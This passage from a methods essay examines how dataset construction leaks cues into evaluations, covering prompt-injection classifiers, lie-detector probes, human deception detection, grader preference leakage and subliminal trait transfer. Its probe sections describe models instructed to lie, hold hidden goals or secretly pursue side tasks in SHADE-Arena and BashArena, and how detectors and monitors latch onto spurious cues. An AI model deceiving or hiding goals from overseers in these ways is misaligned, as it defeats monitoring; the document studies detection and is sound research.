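Another problem with comparing accuracies on the mixed-label datasets is that the two columns use different prompts. The official test sets were separate from the pool of prompts used for LODO, so a difference in difficulty could contribute to the gap. Fomin also compared cross-validation with LODO on the mixed-label datasets. Across five of them, the gap in accuracy ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points, with an average of 12.5 weighted by size. This average excludes BIPIA, a dataset that is 95.3% malicious. Including it would raise the average to 41.1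 points, so a single large dataset can dominate the result.

The headline AUCs have a different weakness. An AUC requires both malicious and benign prompts, so a dataset with only one label cannot have its own. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 training runs, so many of the comparisons are between a malicious prompt scored by one classifier and a benign prompt scored by another. Suppose one classifier gives its malicious prompts 0.9 and its benign prompts 0.6, while a second gives 0.5 and 0.1. Each has an AUC of 1 on its own prompts. But the second classifier's malicious prompts score below the first one's benign prompts, so with equal numbers of each the pooled AUC is only 0.75. Cross-validation also pools scores from several classifiers, but those classifiers are trained on nearly the same data, so their scales should agree.

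The score scales differed in LODO, where the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Fomin prevented one cause of such differences by giving the two labels equal total weight in training. Without this step, removing a malicious dataset would make malicious prompts rarer in training and tend to lower the scores of the held-out prompts.

Calibration is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Within the six mixed-label datasets, where one classifier scores both labels, the LODO AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. On jayavibhav, which had the 25.4-point gap, using the standard cut-off of 0.5 instead of the best one lowered F1 by less than one point.

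Other features of the study make the gap too small. When datasets share a method, leaving one out does not remove the method from training, so LODO understates the loss that a new method would cause. Fomin acknowledges this, and merging Gandalf with Mosscap fixed only the most obvious case. A check also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in other datasets. LODO does not eliminate this leak, although Fomin says it does, because a held-out prompt's copy in another dataset stays in training. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also predicts.

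Fomin then held out whole categories of prompts, and the pooled AUC fell by another 2.8 points. In one category, which had two datasets with similar activations, accuracy was 71.1% when only one was missing from training and 44.6% when both were. Training on the second dataset had evidently improved accuracy on the first, either because the two shared marks or because the classifier learned about that kind of request.

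### Trying to remove the cue

If dataset marks cause the gap, deleting them should reduce it. To find them, Fomin measured how much weight each sparse-autoencoder feature kept when a dataset left the training data. For feature j, with weight wⱼ in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the classifier trained without dataset i, the retention is

rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

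A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.15. Fomin labelled features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Retention can detect cues that a simple comparison of the labels would miss. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good evidence of an attack. However, low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. If a feature responds to a real kind of attack that only one dataset covers, it will also lose its weight when that dataset is removed.

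Deleting the shortcuts identified in Llama lowered the average LODO AUC on the mixed-label datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result is equally consistent with the deleted features never having mattered much.

Seven attempts to improve LODO performance also failed to close the gap:

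| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
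| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

All of these changes are small, though they are in accuracy and so can't be subtracted from the AUC gap of 8.4 points. The second fix is the most informative. It raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference on average. Fomin infers that information about the dataset overlaps with information about harm. Some overlap is inevitable when most of the datasets have a single label, since anything that separates malicious from benign prompts also separates those datasets. An algorithm can't separate the differences due to harm from those due to formatting without more information, which developers can supply by using each construction method to collect both malicious and benign prompts.

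### Lie detectors trained on instructions

One common method of training lie detectors labels each example by the instruction the language model received. The developer tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. A probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that ignores the last five tokens (word pieces) of the reply. The remaining text might be only "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

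The wording of the reply is identical in both classes, which removes any cue from topic or style. The classes differ only in the instruction, so the probe may learn to detect an intention to deceive, or only the effects of having read a request to act deceptively. In real use, a model may lie without having received such a request.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, but the variance alone does not show this, because a probe that responded only to the wording of the instructions would also change when the wording changed.

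Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that how a test is built affects the score. With the standard instructions, the average AUC over ten deception datasets was 0.689, but the scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The highest came from a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, as in training. They also wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception and generated a test for each by prompting the model either to deceive in that way or not to. The prompts used new wording, but an instruction still determined whether the model deceived. On some of these tests the matching probes scored 0.99 or more.

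For comparison, they trained probes on 80% of each of the ten datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They treat this as the best achievable performance, but because the split was random, these probes could use any patterns left by how the dataset was built. The gap between 0.689 and 0.993 therefore reflects both a real failure to transfer and inflation in the higher score.

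### Putting true and false answers under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing kinds of probe on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers came from the model acting as a normal assistant and the false ones from the model in character. The system prompt therefore predicted the label perfectly. In the second test, they placed both answers after the character's system prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished them.

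They also built tests in which one suspected cue favored the wrong answer. In the compliance test, for example, the instruction is to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones, so a probe that detects compliance with instructions instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher.

The AUCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid the cues.

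| Probe and its training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Zou RepE: nearly the same data, fitted differently | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Cooney DYL: replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat: true and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
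| Marks/Bürger Lie: true and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes trained on instructions fell below chance when the prompt stopped giving the answer, while the probes trained on true and false replies in comparable contexts were almost unaffected. This fits the explanation that the way the data were built introduced a cue. But placing both answers under the character's prompt also makes the true answer less likely and less compliant, so any of the three changes could cause a drop. The two RepE probes had nearly the same training data but scored 0.438 and 0.824, so the fitting method matters too.

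The DolusChat row shows that removing one cue can leave another in place. In its training data, the system prompt doesn't predict whether a reply is true, but the true reply always agrees with information in the prompt and the false reply contradicts it. The probe did well on the shared prompt but failed almost completely on compliance, scoring 0.032. As with the reversed cue in the first section's example, this score shows that the probe depends on the cue, but doesn't measure how well it would do without it.

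The new probe's perfect compliance score is weak evidence of general ability, because its designers added training examples in which the compliant answer is false. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. Even there, the answers may contain cues other than truth, because the false ones were written in character and the true ones by a neutral assistant, and their tone still differs when they share a prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Cooney probe passed all three tests for specific cues but scored 0.171 with a shared prompt, so von Klinski and colleagues expect that other cues have yet to be found.

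### Varying construction across 28 families

Another approach is to train on so many construction methods that no single cue works throughout. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format, and labelled each transcript by whether the final reply is a knowing falsehood. In 19 families they started from an existing dataset of honest and deceptive answers and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?":

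| First answer | Final reply "Yes" | Final reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so a classifier has to relate the two. Balancing only the labels is less effective, because every honest first answer could still go with a truthful final reply.

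Five other families contain replies that models wrote themselves in games, under pressure to lie, or after a long transcript of disreputable behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues added replies from other sources to these families, because a probe might otherwise learn whether the model wrote the text. The last four families cover special cases, such as false reports about earlier tool use. The full dataset has equal numbers of each label, controls for transcript length and number of messages, and includes at most 8,000 transcripts per family.

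Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where a model carries out a task with software tools and, in some sessions, secretly pursues a second task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the model's actions. This is a demanding test of transfer because the sessions look very different from most of the training transcripts. But the model pursues the second task because it is instructed to, and the honest sessions contain no such instruction. The steps before the model starts on the secret task partly control for this, since they count as honest even though the instruction is already present. SHADE-Arena also has only 14 scenarios. They calculated their margins of error by resampling its 700 sessions, which ignores the similarity of sessions within a scenario.

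Another test removes all cues in the text by comparing two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, only one of which had been trained to have that goal. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995. In tests on eight models with hidden goals, the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged, which probably left the clearer cases.

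Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training data from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Each sample included equal numbers from all 28 families, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding transcripts rather than construction methods. Testing the benefit of adding construction methods would require training on fewer families while keeping the total number of transcripts constant. The dataset's variety is also limited, since only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe most of the dataset as artificial.

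### Twenty-five years of detecting human lies

Research on human lying has the same weakness on a larger scale. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 models for classifying written or transcribed statements. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on an independent sample. They used cross-validation for 47% and a random hold-out set for 26%.

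After adjusting for differences such as data source and model type, Loconte and colleagues estimated an average accuracy of 81.1% under cross-validation, 81.7% on random hold-out sets and 76.4% on a different dataset. The 4.7-point drop from cross-validation to a different dataset probably underestimates the loss from changing the construction method, because a different dataset may still have been built in the same way. In some earlier studies that changed the domain, for instance by training on false opinions and testing on false intentions, accuracy fell to chance.

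A quarter of the reports used the Deceptive Opinion Spam datasets. The genuine reviews come from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore separate the labels by recognising the two sources, and this will count as detecting deception in cross-validation. Loconte and colleagues point out that this may have inflated the reported accuracies.

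### Choosing a test set by its distance from the training data

A test set published separately from the training set may still have been built by the same method. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, noted that researchers often trained sentiment classifiers on IMDb and tested them on SST, although both consist of movie reviews. They measured how similar two datasets were by using a language model to turn each text into a vector, averaging the vectors within each dataset, and calculating the cosine similarity of the averages. IMDb and SST scored 84.62 out of 100, while Amazon product reviews and SST scored 33.70.

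One benchmark includes at most one dataset from each text source, excludes datasets close in meaning to the training data, and favors those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy. These rules prevent some obvious mistakes, but they do not test for cues shared between the training and test data. The average vector used to compare datasets mostly reflects subject matter and style, and a model can still use the same cue on two datasets about different subjects. A large drop in accuracy may only mean that the new items are harder.

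Yuan and colleagues selected SearchQA as one of their benchmark's three test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. SearchQA differs from SQuAD in both source and format, since its questions come from an archive of quiz questions and its passages from web searches. But *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) later found that it was a poor guide to whether models use shortcuts.

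They studied five shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase that lies close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much a model's accuracy fell on the second group. They ranked a set of SQuAD-trained models by this drop and compared the ranking with the models' scores on other datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Finally, they trained a model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

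| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop without shortcuts, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (same source as training) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Elsewhere the study gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA. A τ of 0.25 means that about 62% of model pairs were in the same order in the SearchQA ranking as in the shortcut ranking, compared with 50% expected by chance. For SQuAD's own validation set, the figure was 85%. SQuAD had an advantage because the shortcut ranking used the same validation questions, but this does not explain why SearchQA and NaturalQuestions agreed with the shortcut ranking so much less than the other three outside datasets did.

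The last column shows that the datasets share shortcuts despite their separate origins. A model trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. When tested on these datasets, a SQuAD-trained model may therefore gain points by using shortcuts that the test is meant to expose.

But datasets that shared shortcuts were not always bad tests. The model trained on TriviaQA depended heavily on shortcuts, yet scores on TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are poor tests because their unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of the passage, makes scores depend on how well a model handles that format. They did not test this explanation.

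A developer choosing a test set should therefore compare how the candidates were made before comparing their subjects or scores. In the best candidates, every construction method produced examples of both labels, and none of the methods was used to build the training data. If the developer knows the training set's shortcuts, they can also train a model on each candidate and check whether it learns them. If it does, the developer should separately score the test items that the shortcuts cannot solve, rather than automatically reject the dataset.

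## Separating training and test data by who wrote them

Training and test data built by different methods can still have the same authors. The same people may write both datasets in different formats, or the same language model may generate both from different prompts. Patterns in their writing can then become cues that the training and test data share.

### Writers, labellers, instruction designers and graders

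The writer, labeller and grader in the provenance record can link the two datasets, and so can the instruction designer, who gives writers and labellers their task description and examples. One person or model may fill several of these roles.

| Role | How it can link training and test data |
|---|---|
| Writer | Favourite phrases or topics go with certain answers |
| Labeller | Both datasets reward one person's judgement, such as a low threshold for "offensive" |
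| Instruction designer | Many writers imitate the same example |
| Grader | The model has learned the style that the grader prefers |

The people who design the writing instructions are easy to overlook because they may not write any items. Suppose the instructions for writing harmful requests include an example that begins "Explain how to", and fifty writers imitate it. If forty of them supply the training data and the other ten supply the test data, both sets will contain that opening even though they share no writers. The choice of instructions also mattered a great deal for Natarajan and colleagues' lie detectors, although those instructions were for a language model rather than human writers.

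### Three experiments on writers

Researchers often build datasets by paying people online to write items, and they commonly recruit a few good workers who each write many. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, investigated whether this inflates scores. They chose three datasets that recorded who wrote each item. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and CommonsenseQA has ones about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers received a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

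| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share by the five most productive writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without writer IDs | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer IDs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change with one productive writer held out (points) | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Change with five minor writers held out (points) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

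In their first experiment, Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on items with the writer's ID added to the text. The ID contains no information about science or common sense, so it can help only if writers have habits that predict the answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). These habits could still matter where the gain is small, because a model that recognises a writer from the text already has much of the information in the ID.

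Geva and colleagues next tested whether BERT could recognise writers by training it to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset and to label everyone else "other". The F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

Finally, they held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, and then five groups of five people who had written few items. They compared the scores with those on random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.7 points. The largest drop, 23.3 points, came from only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The CommonsenseQA groups were also small, and their results varied widely between runs. In MNLI each group wrote at least 6,000 items, so the rises and falls there probably reflect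 real differences between writers.

### Separating style from difficulty

A model may score low on a new writer's questions only because those questions are hard. Easy questions can also hide the benefit of having trained on the same writer's work. Suppose a model scores 60% on a random split. On one writer's easy questions, it would score 72% if it had trained on other questions by that writer and 62% if it had not. Holding this writer out gives a score two points above the random split, even though training on the writer's other questions would have raised the score by ten points.

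Geva and colleagues designed an augmentation test to separate the two explanations. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's items into the training set, removed the same number of other items to keep its size constant, and tested the model on the writer's remaining items. Training on some of the writer's items should make little difference if the items are simply hard, but should raise the model's score if the problem is the writer's unfamiliar style.

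Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five productive writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For three of the five CommonsenseQA writers, accuracy on their held-out questions had been higher than on the random split, so the hold-out scores alone would not have shown the effect. On MNLI the scores hardly changed, which suggests that its writers differed mostly in how difficult their examples were.

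The moved items may also share a topic with the remaining ones, so the test does not completely isolate style. In OpenBookQA, two questions by the same writer might be based on the same scientific fact. A developer can control for this by moving only items whose source texts are not used by any remaining item.

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. The test set should also have many writers, to keep its effective size large.

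### Writers who take shortcuts

Some writers leave more cues than others. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 online workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. They recorded the workers' time and keystrokes and looked for signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage, reusing wording, or taking the answer from the first or last sentence. These signs correlated moderately with the workers' results on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong.

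Questions by workers who showed many of these signs of taking shortcuts were generally easier for models to answer from incomplete information. Even over the whole dataset, a model that did not see the question chose the right option 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from three sources and tested them on the remaining questions. They repeated this for six signs of shortcut-taking and for one measure that combined them.

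| Source of the training questions | Accuracy, combined measure | Average over all seven measures |
|---|---|---|
| The third of writers with the strongest signs | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| Randomly chosen writers | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Random questions by all writers | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Malaviya and colleagues say that they replicated the result of Geva and colleagues, but on average, holding out random writers did not lower accuracy. The model reached about 87% accuracy after training on only 330 to 415 questions, which suggests that it could already do most of the task and so would have had little to gain from learning the writers' habits.

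Training on the shortcut-takers' questions lowered accuracy by more than three points on five of the seven measures. Part of this drop may come from harder test questions rather than worse training data. When the shortcut-takers' questions were used for training, only the more careful writers' questions were left for testing, and Malaviya and colleagues found that these more often require reasoning across several sentences. To separate the two causes, one would have to test all the models on the same questions.

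### Why new labellers often cost little

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, studied people who labelled existing texts instead of writing new ones. They trained models to predict each person's own label, and tested them on labellers who did or did not appear in the training data. These are the accuracies for BERT given only the text, on the five datasets with more than 50 labellers:

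| Task | Labellers | Familiar labellers | New labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Emotion | 82 | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 496 | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 43.9% |

The differences are probably small because labellers, unlike writers, do not affect the text. In the three datasets of Geva and colleagues, writers composed each item around its answer, so their phrasing could come to predict the answer. A model given only the text cannot identify who labelled it. It can learn how labellers judge such texts on average, but new labellers from the same pool will probably judge them similarly.

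Deng and colleagues also gave the model a learned summary of each labeller's identity and past labels. Sentiment accuracy then rose to 64.6% for labellers seen in training but fell to 37.9% for new ones. The labellers therefore did differ, and a model could use those differences when given information about labellers it had been trained on.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The columns use different test items, which may account for some of the three-point drop on sentiment. A text with several labellers can also appear in both the training and test data, with different labels, so the test texts in the second column are not necessarily new.

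Using the same labellers for training and test data can still be a problem in some designs. If one person labels all the items from one source, a model can infer the labeller from the text. If a few like-minded people label everything, the model learns their shared view and scores higher on the test for it. Measuring how much the score depends on that view requires labels from people outside the group.

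### One language model behind several names

When three teams generate data with the same language model, the record may list three names even though one model wrote all the data. A model can have a very recognisable style. A classifier in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) identified which of ten models had written a passage with 98.15% accuracy. A second classifier reached 98.7% on passages from seven models, but its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style, compared with 14% for guessing. Models are not always so easy to tell apart. The best classifier in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith et al., 2025) was only 71% accurate.

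*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of letting a model write and grade its own test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated every text into English. Xu and colleagues ranked the translations from first to third and compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests.

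When a separate program graded the translations, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on the test it had written. When the model that wrote the test also graded the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model came first in its own ranking. All three models had the same instructions to vary topics, lengths and styles, but in a closer look at Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts.

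The other models' rankings are only a proxy for true quality. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which models write repetitively, and expect these model-specific patterns to be minimal in languages such as English. But *Silencer* (2025) finds that benchmarks outside translation also favour the model that generated them, and attributes this bias to several causes.

### Graders that favour related models

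Language models now often grade each other's answers to open-ended questions. A grader that also wrote a model's training data may score that model higher because their answers are similar. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two existing benchmarks.

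Let W_own be the share of comparisons a student wins when its own teacher judges, and W_other the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. The formula for the preference leakage score simplifies to the average, over the two students, of

(W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other)

If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is 24%. A score of zero means the choice of judge makes no difference on average.

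| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure depends on disagreement between the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, so it would not detect a preference that both share. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore do not show that the judges are impartial.

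Li and colleagues also tested graders that were related to the teacher but not identical to it. In one experiment, the judge's student generated the data for a new student, which therefore never trained on the judge's own text. The results below are for GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relation between the grader and the author of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
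| The author is the grader's student, using the same prompts as before | 19.3% |
| The author is the grader's student, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Almost all of the bias remained after the extra generation. Using graders from another series of the same family nearly eliminated it, but those graders were also older models and may have judged less consistently, which could also have lowered the score.

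Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini it dropped only from 18.8% to 14.6%. A trained classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, but the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so asking a grader whether it recognises a model is not a useful check.

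Human judgements provide stronger evidence that the higher scores are undeserved. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers, one of them from a student of GPT-4, for which people had already picked the better answer. When GPT-4 judged these pairs, it wrongly preferred its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. Correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this difference to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it.

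The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Where possible, developers can avoid it by grading with an answer key or a program.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model that writes training data can affect the test score of a student model trained on them, even when the data are unrelated to the test. This is called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, the experimenters instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a copy of the same model on the rest. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

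Researchers disagree about how readily this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this comparison used one learning rate for every size, though smaller additions need a higher one. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest additions gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different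 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect does not depend on LoRA. But the reported results use the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so they show what is possible under favourable conditions rather than what is typical.

A test can easily miss a transferred trait. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a different colour. A test for the original trait would not detect these.

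The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used copies of GPT-4.1 nano that each preferred a particular animal to paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that another model rated as faithful and that contained no telltale words, then trained student models on them. The students' preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of students whose teacher had no stated preference, and their preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. Two other animals showed gains of less than three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. Paraphrases of insults to dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

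*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill rather than an animal preference. The experimenters trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained a student model on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Part of the student's score comes from the labelled counting examples used to train the teacher, which the student never saw, so the improvement should not be attributed to generalisation from unrelated instructions to counting. A developer who checks only the student's own data for overlap with the test will not find this link.

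Using a teacher from a different model family reduces the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer largely to patterns specific to one model, and Feng and colleagues found that preferences passed only weakly between different base models through number lists. However, they describe stronger transfer between models in related experiments with ordinary text, where readers could often find subtle traces of the preference. Most of this work concerns simple preferences, and it is still unknown how well more complex behaviour passes between models.

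None of these experiments measures the total inflation when one model writes the training data, writes the test and grades the answers. Xu and colleagues tested the models that wrote the tests, not students trained on their data, and Li and colleagues used existing benchmark questions. An experiment with two unrelated teacher models could measure the total. Each teacher would write a test and the training data for one student. Both students would take both tests, and both teachers would grade every answer. The total inflation would be the students' average score when their own teacher wrote and graded the test, minus their average score when the other teacher did both. Each test and each grader would appear once on each side of the subtraction, so overall differences in difficulty and strictness would cancel out. Scores from the cases in which one teacher wrote the test and the other graded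 it would show how much each role contributes.

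## Separating training and test data by time

Test items made by new methods and new authors can still come from the same period as the training data. If they do, they share the training data's news and vocabulary, and a language model may have been trained on the items themselves or on reports of the events they describe. A developer can prevent this by comparing dates, but each item has several dates, and which one matters depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support.

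### Four dates

The provenance record already has the dates on which each item was written and published. Claims about time can also depend on two other dates:

- The event date is when the thing the item describes happened. For a forecasting question, it is when the outcome became known.
- The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in the model's training data.

| Claim | Ordering it requires |
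|---|---|
| The classifier will work on next year's data | Authors wrote all the test items after all the training items |
| The model has not seen the test item | The item's content first appeared, in any form, after the cutoff |
| The model can forecast events | The outcome became known after the cutoff, and any documents given to the model date from before the forecast |
| The model forecasts as well as people, without copying them | As above, and people's forecasts also appeared after the cutoff |
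| A method can detect which texts a model trained on | The texts it trained on and the texts it did not have the same spread of dates |

Text that appears on a website after a model's release is not necessarily new to the model. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The books that counted as unseen by the model were added to the library after the model's release, but they were first published between 1850 and 1910. Other copies, or long quotations, may already have been on the web for years.

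Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. But a stated cutoff may cover only the main training text, not user feedback that the developer collected later. The release date is a safer limit if the developer does not update the model or add newer facts to its system prompt.

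### The time-stratified split and its control

In a time-stratified split, a developer trains a model on data from one period and tests it on data from a later one. If the score is low, the model may be out of date, or the later items may be harder. To tell these apart, the developer can train a second model on data that overlap the test period and give both models the same test.

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) separated training and test data by time, using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The task was to predict which comments the newspaper's moderators had rejected. The last eight months were the evaluation period. One classifier was trained only on earlier comments. A control classifier was trained on the same number of comments drawn from all 20 months, 32.7% of them from the evaluation period.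 No comment appeared in both training and test data.

The control had an F1 of 0.632, and the classifier with only earlier data had 0.590. Their monthly scores were:

| Month | Training data overlap the test period | Training data stop before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
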